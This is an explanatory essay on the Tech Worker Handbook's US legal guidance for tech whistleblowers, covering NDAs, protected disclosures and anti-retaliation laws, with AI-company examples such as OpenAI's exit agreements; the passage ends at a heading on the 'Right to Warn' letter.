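# The Tech Worker Handbook's legal guidance on NDAs and protected disclosure

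## What the Handbook's legal guide is and how to use it

The Tech Worker Handbook is a free online guide for US tech workers deciding whether to speak out about wrongdoing at work. Ifeoma Ozoma, who had worked on public policy at Pinterest, launched it on 6 October 2021. Its four parts cover law, the media, security and the stories of past whistleblowers. The legal guide is available as a 93-page PDF and as web pages. It covers agreements that restrict what workers may say, the people and agencies they can report to, hiring a lawyer, and government programs that pay for information.

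In *Welcome to the Tech Worker Handbook*, Ozoma contrasts her project with the "employee handbooks" that companies give new hires, which in her view contain what the employer wants workers to know and nothing that workers need to protect themselves. She intends it for everyone at a tech company, including warehouse staff and content moderators as well as senior engineers. She also makes clear that she is not urging workers to blow the whistle.

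### Who made it

Ozoma had been through the process herself. She resigned from Pinterest after two years, then spoke publicly about the race and gender discrimination she experienced there (Ozoma and De Angelis, 2026). She began with a series of tweets one morning in June 2020 (Karimi, *This former tech worker is helping change laws for people who get laid off*). Protests over the killing of George Floyd were under way, and Pinterest had put out a statement about the pain of its Black employees. By speaking, Ozoma broke a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that limits what a worker may reveal. She went on to champion California's Silenced No More Act, which bars NDAs that stop employees from talking about illegal harassment and discrimination (Hendrix, 2021, *How to Build a Slingshot to Take on Big Tech Goliaths*).

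Most of the legal guide is other people's work. The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers and helps them work with journalists, compiled it after months of interviews with tech whistleblowers and lawyers, according to the organization's *Launch of The Tech Worker Handbook*. The Whistleblowing International Network's catalogue credits Ozoma as the writer of the *US Tech Worker's Handbook* (2021) and The Signals Network as its publisher, which fits the Handbook as a whole better than the legal part. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organization of eBay's founder, provided the funding, according to Axios' *Tech whistleblower launches site for tech whistleblowers*.

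The guide's web introduction, The Signals Network's *Legal*, names the people who gave interviews or reviewed the text. The whistleblowers include Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, who helped expose the blood-testing company Theranos, and Jack Poulson, who resigned in protest from Google's AI division. The lawyers include Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project, a nonprofit that defends whistleblowers; Mary Inman and Leah Judge of the law firm Constantine Cannon; Stephen Kohn, who has brought whistleblower cases since 1984; and Ben Wizner of the American Civil Liberties Union.

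The lawyers profiled in The Tech Worker Handbook's *Acknowledgments* are a strong group, but they represent whistleblowers, employees, journalists and publishers, and none puts the employer's case. Some also have a stake in a route they describe. Constantine Cannon, for example, has won its clients $350 million in whistleblower rewards, according to the guide, and reward lawyers normally take a share. This doesn't make the advice wrong, but it is a reason to check the more absolute statements about what employers cannot do.

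### How the guide is built

The Signals Network's *The Tech Worker Handbook*, the PDF of the legal guide, opens with an "incident" at work and a personal assessment of 51 questions about goals, money, family, anonymity and stamina. The next chapters cover relatives, lawyers, colleagues and unions, reporters, Congress, and regulators. The part with the most law follows, covering NDAs, reward programs, internal reporting and evidence. After that come a glossary, a table of reporting options and a set of timelines for the reward programs. The last pages hold a toolkit, which repeats the personal assessment and adds a sample budget, a blank form for listing a support team and advice on keeping notes.

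One example in the guide's evidence chapter comes from an AI laboratory. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a script in early 2021 to retrieve notes from her corporate email account about incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her and fired her a month later, citing, among other reasons, the removal of confidential documents. The Signals Network reprints *Wired*'s account just before its tips for documenting wrongdoing, which are to make notes at the time, keep them off company devices, and take only what is relevant to the case.

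Much of the text consists of quotations, and the people quoted do not always agree. In a list of fifteen lessons, Devine advises workers to "Stay under the radar at your company as long as possible." Ozoma, quoted soon after, recalls that going on the record was her best protection against retaliation, because a company that punishes a public critic has to do it in public. The Signals Network warns that some quotations may contrast but does not elaborate. These two are compatible because they concern people in different positions. Devine is thinking of an employee who still has a job and access to evidence, while Ozoma had already left Pinterest when she went public. Most of the disagreements are like this, so it is more useful to ask whose situation a quotation describes than to look for the correct one.

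The unattributed passages also have gaps. In a glossary for dealing with reporters, The Signals Network lists fifteen states that always or sometimes require everyone in a conversation to consent to a recording. The main glossary lists eleven that "generally require" it. Both lists may be defensible given the slight difference in wording, but a worker in Michigan or Oregon who read only the main glossary would think that recording a manager was safe.

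The Signals Network acknowledges that the guide covers only US law, apart from a short passage on the UK Parliament, and that it is neither legal advice nor a roadmap to "zero risk". A one-page summary issued a month after the launch repeats that planning and legal support cannot remove all the danger (The Signals Network, 2021). The Tech Worker Handbook's *Contributors* goes further and ranks knowledge of options and terminology well below having a knowledgeable team.

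### The basic terms

An NDA limits what a worker may disclose and to whom. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to speak ill of the company. If an engineer at an AI company gives a reporter unpublished results from a safety test, the NDA is the relevant agreement, even if the results are flattering. If the engineer leaves and posts that the company's leaders are careless about safety, based only on public news reports, the post reveals nothing confidential but may still break a non-disparagement clause.

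Truth is a defense to a defamation claim, but an employer can still sue over a true statement for breach of contract if the worker signed a non-disparagement clause, as The Tech Worker Handbook's *Non-Disclosure Agreements (NDAs)* explains. The same page quotes a journalist who calls confidentiality and non-disparagement promises "flavors" of NDA, and people in the industry do use the term that loosely. The distinction matters because a worker can be bound by one promise but not the other.

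A protected disclosure is a report that a particular law shields from retaliation, a lawsuit, or both. Whether a report qualifies depends on what it is about and who receives it. For example, *Whistleblower Protections* (2026) notes that disclosures by members of the US military must go to authorized recipients and must reasonably evidence wrongdoing. The law that covers these disclosures may not protect the same report if it goes to anyone else.

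Retaliation is punishment by an employer for legally protected activity, and it includes demotion, a pay cut or a worse shift as well as dismissal. A company that fires someone for a disclosure no law covers may have behaved badly, but it hasn't retaliated in the legal sense. In the guide's glossary, The Signals Network shows how broad retaliation can be by reproducing twelve kinds of "personnel action" from the Whistleblower Protection Act. This is slightly misleading because that statute covers federal employees. A worker at a private company has to look for the equivalent list in whichever law applies.

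A reward program pays a whistleblower part of the money that the government recovers. The best-known program is based on the False Claims Act, which rewards people for helping to recover "stolen or improperly withheld public funds" (The Anti-Fraud Coalition, *Overview of Whistleblower Programs*, 2025). The legal guide lists this organization under its older name, Taxpayers Against Fraud. Each program has its own rules and deadline. The deadlines range from several months to several years after the incident, according to The Tech Worker Handbook's *Whistleblowing Reward Programs*. Rewards are separate from protection, and some laws provide only protection. A worker who qualifies for a reward may wait years for it or never receive it.

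### A patchwork of laws

Whistleblower protection in the United States comes from many separate statutes, each written for its own industry or type of misconduct. The Signals Network counts more than fifty that cover corporate employees, many of them overlapping. It adds that private-sector workers in 44 states can also sue in state court under the "public policy exception", which lets an employee claim damages for a dismissal that violates public policy.

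For example, an employee might learn that an AI company skipped a safety test it had promised to run. If the promise appeared only in an internal policy, there may be no agency to tell. If the company told investors that it had run the test, the employee may have evidence of a misleading statement, which falls under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. If the company sold the model to a federal agency under a contract that required the test, the False Claims Act may apply. The employee's legal position is different in each case, even though the danger to the public is the same.

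Lawmakers have begun to write statutes for this industry, but these are also a patchwork. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect at the start of 2026, expressly protects certain AI whistleblowers but applies only to the largest developers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* criticizes the act for leaving out most people who work at AI companies. Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that volunteers may be well placed to notice a safety problem and still fall outside the statutes. They also find that existing protections vary greatly in effectiveness.

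### The order of decisions

It is better to talk to a lawyer early, if possible before reporting anything inside the company. Deadlines may already be running, and an internal report can alert an employer, who may then ask a judge for an injunction (an order not to speak). Most of the guide supports this order. Ozoma's first lesson is to talk to a lawyer as soon as possible, and the timelines from Constantine Cannon begin with finding one, if possible before any internal report. On the opening page, however, The Signals Network lists three steps that, taken literally, put the lawyer last: make a personal assessment, understand the options, then talk to the right lawyer and ally.

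There is a small circularity here. Lawyers specialize, so a worker has to know roughly which law is at stake in order to choose one, and needs a lawyer to know which law is at stake. The Signals Network's way out is to ask the worker for a rough description in legal terms: is this discrimination, fraud, a health hazard? That is enough to find the right kind of lawyer, who can do the precise work. Read as a whole, then, the guide implies this order:

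1. Assess goals, finances and tolerance for risk.
2. See a lawyer early, before making any report.
3. Identify which law, if any, the conduct may break.
4. Choose a recipient whom that law covers.

The assessment is easy to skip, but it deserves more time than it seems to need. Devine warns that someone who quits partway through would have done better to keep quiet. In the sample budget, one lawyer works free at first, another costs $192,000 for a single month (a figure an interviewee gave The Signals Network), and the imaginary whistleblower is $135,430 short after three years. Ozoma said in an episode of Crooked Media's *My Industry is Failing* that she probably would not have hired an attorney if she had had dependents.

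The third step can also give a worker a reason to stop. The Signals Network suggests asking whether the incident breaks a law, a regulation, a company policy or a duty to shareholders. If it breaks only a company policy, the worker has far fewer legal options, and it is far better to learn that from a lawyer before making a disclosure than to find out afterwards.

### How old the text is

The legal guide has hardly changed since its launch, although Ozoma called the Handbook "a living document". In July 2026 the NDA page still matched the 2021 PDF in substance, including a lawyer's remark that the SEC had fined ten companies over restrictive agreements. In August 2026 the introduction still described The Signals Network's work "as of September 2021". The *Acknowledgments* page refers to the Silenced No More Act in the future tense, though the law took effect in January 2022.

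The statistics are the most visibly outdated part of the guide. The reward page covers SEC awards only through fiscal year 2020, by which point the agency had paid more than $562 million to 106 people. The PDF's table of options gives a somewhat later total of about $812 million. By the end of fiscal 2023, the total was almost $2 billion, according to SEC's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*. Some of the legal material was already old at launch, because many of the quotations come from books that Kohn published in 2017 and Devine co-wrote in 2011.

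No revised US edition seems to exist. The Signals Network has since produced versions for the United Kingdom and Ireland, and its overview of the series, *Tech Whistleblowing Guides*, mentioned no update to the US edition as of June 2026. The network's shorter leaflet, *Tech Whistleblowing Essentials*, draws on the legal guide and repeats its NDA text.

After five years, the guide's advice on keeping notes, preparing a family and interviewing a lawyer still holds up well. Its information on named statutes, agency practices and dollar amounts is a starting point that needs checking. *Whistleblower Protections*, from the AI policy group Encode, is newer. Experts in whistleblower law vetted it in July 2025, but that was still two months before California's governor signed the frontier AI law.

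## Working out what a signed agreement can stop you saying

A lawyer will first want to see whatever the worker has signed. This is usually an agreement from the first day of the job and, for people who have left, another from their last day.

The legal guide bases its description of NDAs on reporting by Business Insider's Matt Drange, who reviewed 36 of them in July 2021. They came from workers at companies ranging from Facebook, Google and Apple to small startups. More than two-thirds of those workers weren't sure what their agreement forbade, or whether showing it to a reporter was a breach. People who volunteer their contracts to a journalist are not a random sample, but a majority of private-sector employers in the United States now use such agreements, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark*.

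### Clause by clause

The confidentiality clause usually starts with trade secrets, which are information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that the company takes reasonable steps to protect. At an AI company, model weights and training methods would normally qualify, and unpublished test results might. Courts are most likely to enforce this part of the clause. Most clauses cover much more, though. Drange found some that covered personnel matters and information nobody had marked as confidential. Arnow-Richman, Carlson and colleagues (2022) complain that existing law gives companies "enormous latitude" to decide what counts as confidential.

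Peter Rukin, an employment lawyer quoted in the guide, distinguishes business information from a worker's own experience of the job. He considers clauses about business information legitimate and clauses about a worker's experience less likely to be enforceable. The architecture of an unreleased model is business information, for example, while how a manager handled a complaint is experience. A safety engineer's knowledge is often both, as when a manager overrules a test result.

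Some of the agreements stated that the duty of confidentiality never ends. All the separation agreements in Drange's sample also had a non-disparagement clause, and employment lawyers thought many of these broad enough to cover almost anything a person might say about the company.

An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. It doesn't limit what anyone may say, but it means the arbitrator interprets all the other clauses, usually in private. Since March 2022, federal law has let workers take sexual harassment and sexual assault claims to court despite such a clause.

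### Reports to the government

The Tech Worker Handbook says flatly that no NDA can stop a worker from taking information about a federal violation to the government. This is close to right, and its strongest support is the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which bars anyone from taking "any action to impede" a person from contacting SEC staff directly about a possible securities violation. The rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, expressly counts enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, as such an action. It makes an exception for agreements covering certain information from the legal representation of a client, so a company's in-house lawyer is in a different position from its engineers.

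Only the SEC can bring a case under the rule, but it doesn't have to show that anyone kept quiet. The SEC's page *Whistleblower Protections* explains that the wording of a document can be enough, including a code of conduct or training material. An acceptable clause doesn't make up for one that breaks the rule. The game company Activision Blizzard let departing staff report to agencies but required them to notify the company if an agency asked them for information. The SEC treated the notice requirement as a violation.

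The guide's figure of ten companies fined by 2021 is correct. The SEC's list has fourteen entries up to summer 2021, and ten of them are administrative orders against companies, beginning with the contractor KBR in 2015. By January 2025 the list had reached 34. Eleven of those cases came in a single year, a record, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). In one of the eleven, J.P. Morgan's brokerage paid $18 million over agreements with its clients.

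Then the cases almost stopped. The next settlement, with the retailer Foot Locker, came in May 2026 and was the first under the SEC's current chairman, Paul Atkins. According to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026), 148 departing employees had signed away any right to a whistleblower award, and the company paid $148,000, or $1,000 per agreement. There was no sign that Foot Locker had ever enforced the term. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives no count of such cases, although the previous year's report had emphasized them. A lawyer's remark in the guide that the SEC is "incredibly proactive" fits 2024 better than 2026.

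But the rule hasn't changed, and a report to the SEC doesn't become a breach because the contract leaves out the exception. Missing exceptions are common. Willmer and Weinstein (2023), in *'It's concerning': Tech firms are using NDAs to illegally muzzle whistleblowers*, described complaints filed with the SEC about agreements at Electronic Arts and the payments company Block. Block replied that its code of conduct lets all employees talk to government agencies. Bloomberg's review found at least a dozen companies whose recent agreements left the exception out.

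Rule 21F-17 covers one agency and one kind of violation. For other recipients the answers vary, as The Signals Network shows in the table of options at the back of the PDF:

| Who receives the information | Does telling them breach an NDA, according to the guide? |
|---|---|
| SEC, or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (which regulates derivatives) | No |
| Justice Department, under the False Claims Act | Probably not |
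| Internal Revenue Service | Probably not |
| Advocacy groups | No, if a whistleblower law protects the disclosure |
| Reporters | Usually yes |

The table also has a caveat that the NDA page lacks. About a third of the corporate whistleblower laws passed before 2002 don't prohibit gag clauses, so an employer is free to sue on the NDA. Courts have filled some of that gap. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), for instance, a federal appeals court refused to let a company use settlement agreements to stop employees from talking to the federal agency that investigates job discrimination. "Probably not" is therefore a fair summary for most agencies, and the NDA page would be better if it used the same words.

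### Reporters and the "public interest"

The guide's other broad claim is much less safe to rely on. On the NDA page, The Signals Network writes that NDAs do not bind when information relates to a crime or is "manifestly in the public interest". Most of what whistleblowers tell reporters would pass that test. Yet according to the table, going to the media usually breaches an NDA, and it gives no protection from a lawsuit.

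The table is the better guide to US law. An American judge may refuse to enforce a contract term when a public policy against it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it, but there is no general exception for information that the public would benefit from knowing. The judge decides case by case, after the disclosure, and normally looks for the policy in a statute or in earlier decisions.

The doctrine sometimes protects people who told someone other than the government. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), a surveying firm had promised to keep its results confidential, discovered that its client's oil well ran under a neighbor's land, and told the neighbor. A federal appeals court would not enforce the promise. But the firm had reported a specific legal wrong to its victim, which is very different from giving a newspaper evidence of a risk that no law addresses.

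The phrase may come partly from Europe, where The Signals Network also works. According to its table, the EU's whistleblower directive and many national laws protect people from liability for disclosures, but US law has no equivalent protection. An engineer at an American AI company who gives a reporter unpublished safety results should assume that this breaches the NDA, however much the public needs to know. A court might later excuse the breach, but the engineer shouldn't count on it.

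### Trade secrets and the lawyer's office

The NDA page omits a federal law that bears directly on AI workers. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives individuals immunity from liability under federal and state trade secret law for certain confidential disclosures. The conditions are narrow:

- The recipient is a federal, state or local official, or a lawyer.
- The worker makes the disclosure in confidence.
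- Its sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The act also allows people to disclose a trade secret in a court filing under seal, but it gives no immunity for telling a reporter, a colleague or an advocacy group.

The immunity protects against liability under trade secret law, but the text doesn't mention breach of contract, so a worker may still have to rely on Rule 21F-17 or public policy to defeat the NDA itself. The immunity may also fail to end a lawsuit early. In 2016, a federal judge in Massachusetts declined to dismiss the insurer Unum's suit against a former employee who had given company documents to his lawyer, because the facts needed to establish immunity were not yet before the court.

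Employers have to give notice of this immunity in any confidentiality agreement signed since May 2016, or refer there to a policy that gives it. An employer that does neither can't recover punitive damages or legal fees under the act from the employee who signed.

The act also gives stronger support to advice that the guide oversimplifies. Mary Inman, a whistleblower lawyer, says that talking to a lawyer about private company matters is "never a breach" of an NDA, because attorney-client privilege protects the conversation. But privilege mainly stops others from forcing the conversation into evidence, and doesn't determine whether having it breaches a contract. Her conclusion still holds in practice, because a court would be very unlikely to punish someone for seeking legal advice in confidence.

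Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project warns in the guide that telling a lawyer classified information is especially risky unless the lawyer has the right clearance. He suggests working out beforehand what the worker can lawfully disclose to the lawyer and to anyone else. This concerned few tech workers in 2021, but it matters more now that AI companies do national security work. An engineer on such a project should describe the problem in general terms until the lawyer's clearance is confirmed.

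### Terms that newer laws void

Several laws now void certain confidentiality promises, no matter whom the worker tells. The best known is California's Silenced No More Act. A 2018 law had already barred settlements that hid the facts of sexual harassment and sex discrimination claims. Ozoma's complaint against Pinterest concerned race as well as sex, so that law covered only part of her story. She worked with State Senator Connie Leyva, who wrote the Silenced No More Act, to extend the protection to every form of illegal harassment and discrimination.

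Under the act, a non-disparagement clause in a California separation agreement must leave the worker free to discuss unlawful acts in the workplace, including any conduct the worker has reason to believe is unlawful. The employer must also tell the worker about the right to consult a lawyer and allow at least five business days to do so. The employer may still protect its trade secrets and keep the size of a settlement confidential. The act does not help an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous but can't point to a broken law.

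Washington State passed its own version in 2022. It adds wage violations and conduct that violates a clear mandate of public policy, and it makes an employer who breaks the law liable for at least $10,000. Other states, including New York, New Jersey and Illinois, have narrower or different limits. California's frontier AI law also bars large developers from using contracts to stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities or to managers.

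The federal Speak Out Act of December 2022 makes NDAs and non-disparagement clauses unenforceable in disputes over sexual harassment or assault, but only if the worker signed them before the dispute arose. A settlement signed afterwards can still require silence, and the act doesn't cover race discrimination, fraud or safety.

The *McLaren Macomb* decision is less secure. In February 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labor law, ruled that a Michigan hospital had broken the law merely by offering severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. A federal appeals court upheld the order in September 2024 but declined to endorse the board's wider reasoning. In February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew the guidance on applying the decision. The board tends to reverse such rulings when its majority changes party, so a lawyer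 should check the latest decisions before anyone relies on this one. The ruling has never covered supervisors or managers, whom the statute excludes, and it concerns working conditions, which may not include the risks of a product. The AI policy group Encode cites the case in *Whistleblower Protections* and sensibly warns that such rulings are no "blanket license" to ignore an NDA.

### How unenforceable terms still silence people

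Rukin says in the guide that tech companies don't typically sue employees for breaking NDAs. Jodi Short, a law professor who has studied these agreements, told Drange that many would fail in court but never get there, because the threat of a lawsuit is enough to keep people quiet. Ozoma says people fear having to hire a lawyer, miss work for a deposition and find someone to watch the children.

The first sign of trouble is often a demand letter, which the guide calls a pre-action letter. It threatens a lawsuit unless the worker meets its demands, and it is deliberately long and frightening. The guide advises handing it to a lawyer and letting the lawyer reply. If the company gets an injunction, disobeying it is contempt of court, which can bring civil and sometimes criminal penalties. Even a temporary order may last until the information is no longer news.

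Thomas Le Bonniec listened to Siri recordings for an Apple subcontractor. His contract threatened unspecified "monetary damages" and listed no exceptions. "I thought I may end up broke for the rest of my life," he told Willmer and Weinstein. He went public anyway, and Apple changed how it handled the recordings. People who read a similar clause and stayed silent are harder to find.

Economists have tried to measure that silence by studying what happens when a state restricts NDAs. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) used workers' Glassdoor reviews of their employers to study three states that barred companies from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct. Average company ratings fell by about 5 percent, or a little under 0.2 points for a company rated 3.5 out of 5. Reviews became more negative, complaints to federal agencies rose, and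 workers who posted something negative were less likely to hide details of their identity. The journal PNAS published the work in 2026.

The result is persuasive, but as Sockin and colleagues acknowledge, the same laws also strengthened protection against retaliation, so some of the new candor may have come from that. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) supports this result. It found that after states weakened NDAs about misconduct, the affected companies received more press coverage, with a more negative tone and stronger stock market reactions. The increase was concentrated among large, highly visible companies, a group that includes much of the tech industry.

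#### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement that also barred signers from mentioning that it existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign, although he estimated that the equity was about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

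Within days Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been there. The threat had still worked for years. The company dropped the term and released former employees from their non-disparagement promises, except where the promise was mutual.

In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to give up whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. The alleged terms closely resemble ones the SEC has penalized elsewhere, but publicity led OpenAI to change its contracts before the SEC had announced any case against it. OpenAI is not on the agency's list of cases through January 2025, and the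 next settlement after that was with Foot Locker.

#### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, signed a non-disparagement clause in a 2017 severance agreement. Her memoir, *Careless People*, came out on 11 March 2025. The next day, at Meta's request, an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and disparaging the company. The arbitrator didn't decide whether the book was accurate. The order didn't bind her publisher, and the book became a bestseller. She testified before a Senate subcommittee that April.

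In June 2026 she sued Meta in federal court in California, arguing that it had violated her First Amendment rights by using an arbitrator to silence her, according to Law360's *Facebook's Ex-Policy Director Sues Meta Over Gag Order*. The argument has an obvious difficulty, since the amendment restrains the government and Meta is a private company. At the latest reported stage, in August 2026, the temporary order was seventeen months old, and she was asking the judge to throw out an arbitration decision that was still preliminary. Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* reported Meta's answer that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payout.

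Her case exposes a gap in the guide, which says that injunctions are easier to get in Europe than in the United States. That may be true in court, since US judges are wary of restraining speech in advance, but Meta used arbitration and didn't need a judge. It therefore makes sense for a worker with both a non-disparagement clause and an arbitration clause to read them together.

### Before signing

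Ozoma advises workers not to sign an exit agreement if the company offers no pay or benefits in return. There is rarely a reason to, because the worker gives up rights and receives nothing. Refusing avoids new promises, typically non-disparagement and a release of legal claims, but the agreement from the first day of the job still applies, including the duty to protect confidential information. OpenAI's case complicates the rule, because the company was offering people equity they already owned. Anyone with equity should have a lawyer read the stock documents as well as the exit agreement.

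If the company offers money, Ozoma leaves it to the worker to decide whether to sign, and the terms are often negotiable. Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, suggests asking the company to name people who may not speak badly of the worker. A company can't realistically promise silence from thousands of employees, but it can promise it for a manager and a few executives. Mutual terms can also keep a worker bound, however. When OpenAI released former staff from their agreements, it did not release those whose agreements were mutual.

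Workers may also want to ask for an end date, a written exception for reports to any government agency, and permission to discuss unlawful conduct with anyone. A company that refuses the agency exception mostly can't enforce the agreement against such reports, and the SEC accepts copies of such agreements as tips.

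## Deciding whom to tell, and where protection ends

Even when an NDA can't stop someone from reporting, the company may still fire them for it. Other statutes protect against that, but only if they cover both the subject of the report and the person or agency that receives it.

Two Boeing auditors told a Seattle newspaper about problems with the company's financial controls, and Boeing fired them. Financial controls are central to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law against corporate fraud, but in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011) a federal appeals court ruled that the act didn't protect the auditors. It covers reports to federal agencies, Congress and supervisors, but not to the press.

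### The table of reporting options

The Signals Network's table covers ten options: six government programs that take tips, two statutes for employees of federal contractors, the media, and civil society groups. Most entries cover the same twelve questions, including what a worker can report, whether the worker will remain anonymous, whether the report breaches an NDA, whether the company can sue, and whether the worker can talk to a journalist at the same time. The table has no entry for Congress or managers, although other chapters discuss both.

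The comparison below takes its answers on anonymity from the guide and adds the main retaliation laws.

| Recipient | Does anonymity hold? | Which laws forbid retaliation for the report? |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | Most likely, unless the case needs the worker as a witness | Dodd-Frank; Sarbanes-Oxley at public companies; many state laws |
| Congress | Depends on the office | Sarbanes-Oxley; the contractor statutes; some state laws |
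| Manager | Rarely, except through a good hotline | Sarbanes-Oxley; the contractor statutes, if the manager handles misconduct; some state laws |
| Civil society group | Not necessarily | Rarely any |
| Journalist | Depends on the agreement with the journalist | Rarely any |

None of these routes rules out a lawsuit, and two of the guide's answers on this point are misleading. For the contractor statutes, the guide responds to the question about being sued with a list of approved recipients and a procedure for retaliation complaints, which does not answer it. For the media, the table gives "No" as the answer to whether the worker will have to appear in court, but a company can bring a source to court by suing for breach of contract.

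Congress is useful mainly for applying pressure. An office can push a slow regulator or hold a hearing, and a company that knows Congress is watching may hesitate to retaliate. But many offices are overwhelmed, so The Signals Network suggests going through an experienced organization, keeping the first disclosure short, and getting a lawyer's view of which federal laws are involved. In 2021–22 the House, but not the Senate, had a rule requiring members to protect whistleblowers' identities. A worker should ask what the current rules are.

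The guide favors constructively raising the problem with a manager who can fix it. A central hotline mostly passes cases along. The Signals Network calls an internal report "by no means necessary" before going to a regulator, which is correct under most laws. But under New York's general whistleblower statute, workers are expected to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, unless, for example, the danger is imminent or they reasonably expect the company to destroy evidence.

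Involving a civil society group can make a company more cautious. Ben Wizner of the American Civil Liberties Union recalls helping a whistleblower from an AI company who considered publishing a blog post with such a group, so that the company would have to deal with the group as well. But the group may put its cause ahead of the worker's interests, and attorney-client privilege doesn't cover the worker's conversations with the group unless it is acting as the worker's lawyer.

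The guide also mistakenly describes a Dodd-Frank category of registered "Analyst" organizations that can report to regulators while the worker stays out of the process. No such register exists, and under SEC rules only an individual can be a whistleblower. A group can still send the SEC a tip, but an engineer who relies on that tip may have no protection under Dodd-Frank.

### The main laws against retaliation

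The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers the strongest remedy for securities matters. A worker can go straight to federal court and recover double back pay. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers about suspected securities violations, and the company fired him. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he wasn't a whistleblower under the act because he had not told the SEC. SEC rules now also require workers to report in writing before the retaliation. This is why Constantine Cannon, in the guide's timelines, suggests a short "placeholder" tip for anyone who needs protection at once.

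Sarbanes-Oxley protects people who tell only a supervisor, but it mainly covers companies with publicly traded securities or a duty to file reports with the SEC, along with their subsidiaries. It protects engineers at Google or Microsoft, but usually not those at a privately held AI company. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended the act to employees of a public company's private contractors, but that case concerned firms that run mutual funds, and lower courts have been reluctant to apply it to every supplier. A worker has only 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. Somers could have used this law but never filed a complaint.

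For employees of federal contractors and grant recipients, the main statute is 41 U.S.C. 4712. It covers reports of gross mismanagement of a contract, gross waste of federal funds, abuse of authority, violations of law related to the contract, and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The worker can report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, the federal official who manages the contract, law enforcement, a court, or someone at the company whose job includes investigating misconduct. The worker has three years to complain to the inspector general of the agency that awarded the contract, and can sue in federal court if the complaint fails or 210 days pass without a decision.

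A nearly identical statute covers Defense Department and NASA contractors. The guide cites it as 10 U.S.C. 2409, but it is now 10 U.S.C. 4701. Section 4712 also excludes disclosures about work for intelligence agencies, a significant exception for AI companies with such customers. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026), the House debated a bill on 30 November that would also protect contractors when a federal employee orders the reprisal, but postponed the vote.

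State law covers some of the remaining cases. A worker bringing a public-policy claim usually has to point to a policy in a statute, regulation or constitution, and some states count only reports to outside authorities. California Labor Code section 1102.5 is broader and clearer. It covers private companies of any size and protects reports to a government agency or to a manager. The worker needs only reasonable cause to believe that someone broke a federal, state or local rule. If the employer punishes the worker within 90 days of the report, California law presumes retaliation until the employer rebuts it.

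### One engineer, one missing test

If an engineer at a privately held AI company in California discovers the skipped safety test described earlier, their position depends largely on whom the company told that it had run the test.

If the company told investors this, it may have committed securities fraud, provided the test would have mattered to a reasonable investor. Private companies can commit securities fraud too, as the SEC's 2018 case against Theranos showed. The engineer would get Dodd-Frank protection by reporting to the SEC in writing, but not by telling only a manager. Sarbanes-Oxley probably doesn't apply, so an engineer who told only a manager would depend on section 1102.5. Telling only a member of Congress would give even weaker protection, because Dodd-Frank doesn't cover it and section 1102.5 refers to government agencies. Talking to a journalist might get faster results,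 but none of these laws would cover the conversation. The safest order is to report to the SEC in writing first, then tell a manager if there is a reason to, and go to the press last, if at all.

If a federal agency bought the product under a contract that required the test, section 4712 applies and the False Claims Act may too. The engineer can then safely go to Congress or the agency's inspector general. Inside the company, the compliance office is a better choice than a team leader, who may not be responsible for investigating misconduct.

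The company might instead have made its false claim about testing only to customers. Such a claim can be a deceptive practice, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices, but no general federal law protects people who report to the FTC. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) describes a bill to protect them, which three members of Congress proposed in October 2026. Until such a bill passes, the Californian engineer can rely on section 1102.5, but a colleague in another state may have no protection.

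The case is hardest when the company broke no law. It promised the test in an internal policy, told nobody outside the company about the promise, and then skipped the test. Dodd-Frank, Sarbanes-Oxley and section 1102.5 do not apply, because each depends on a violation. If the company is a federal contractor, the engineer could try to rely on the "substantial and specific danger" wording in section 4712, although a court might require a link to the federal contract. Otherwise, the engineer can lose the job for reporting a real danger and have no remedy.

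### The "Right to Warn" letter

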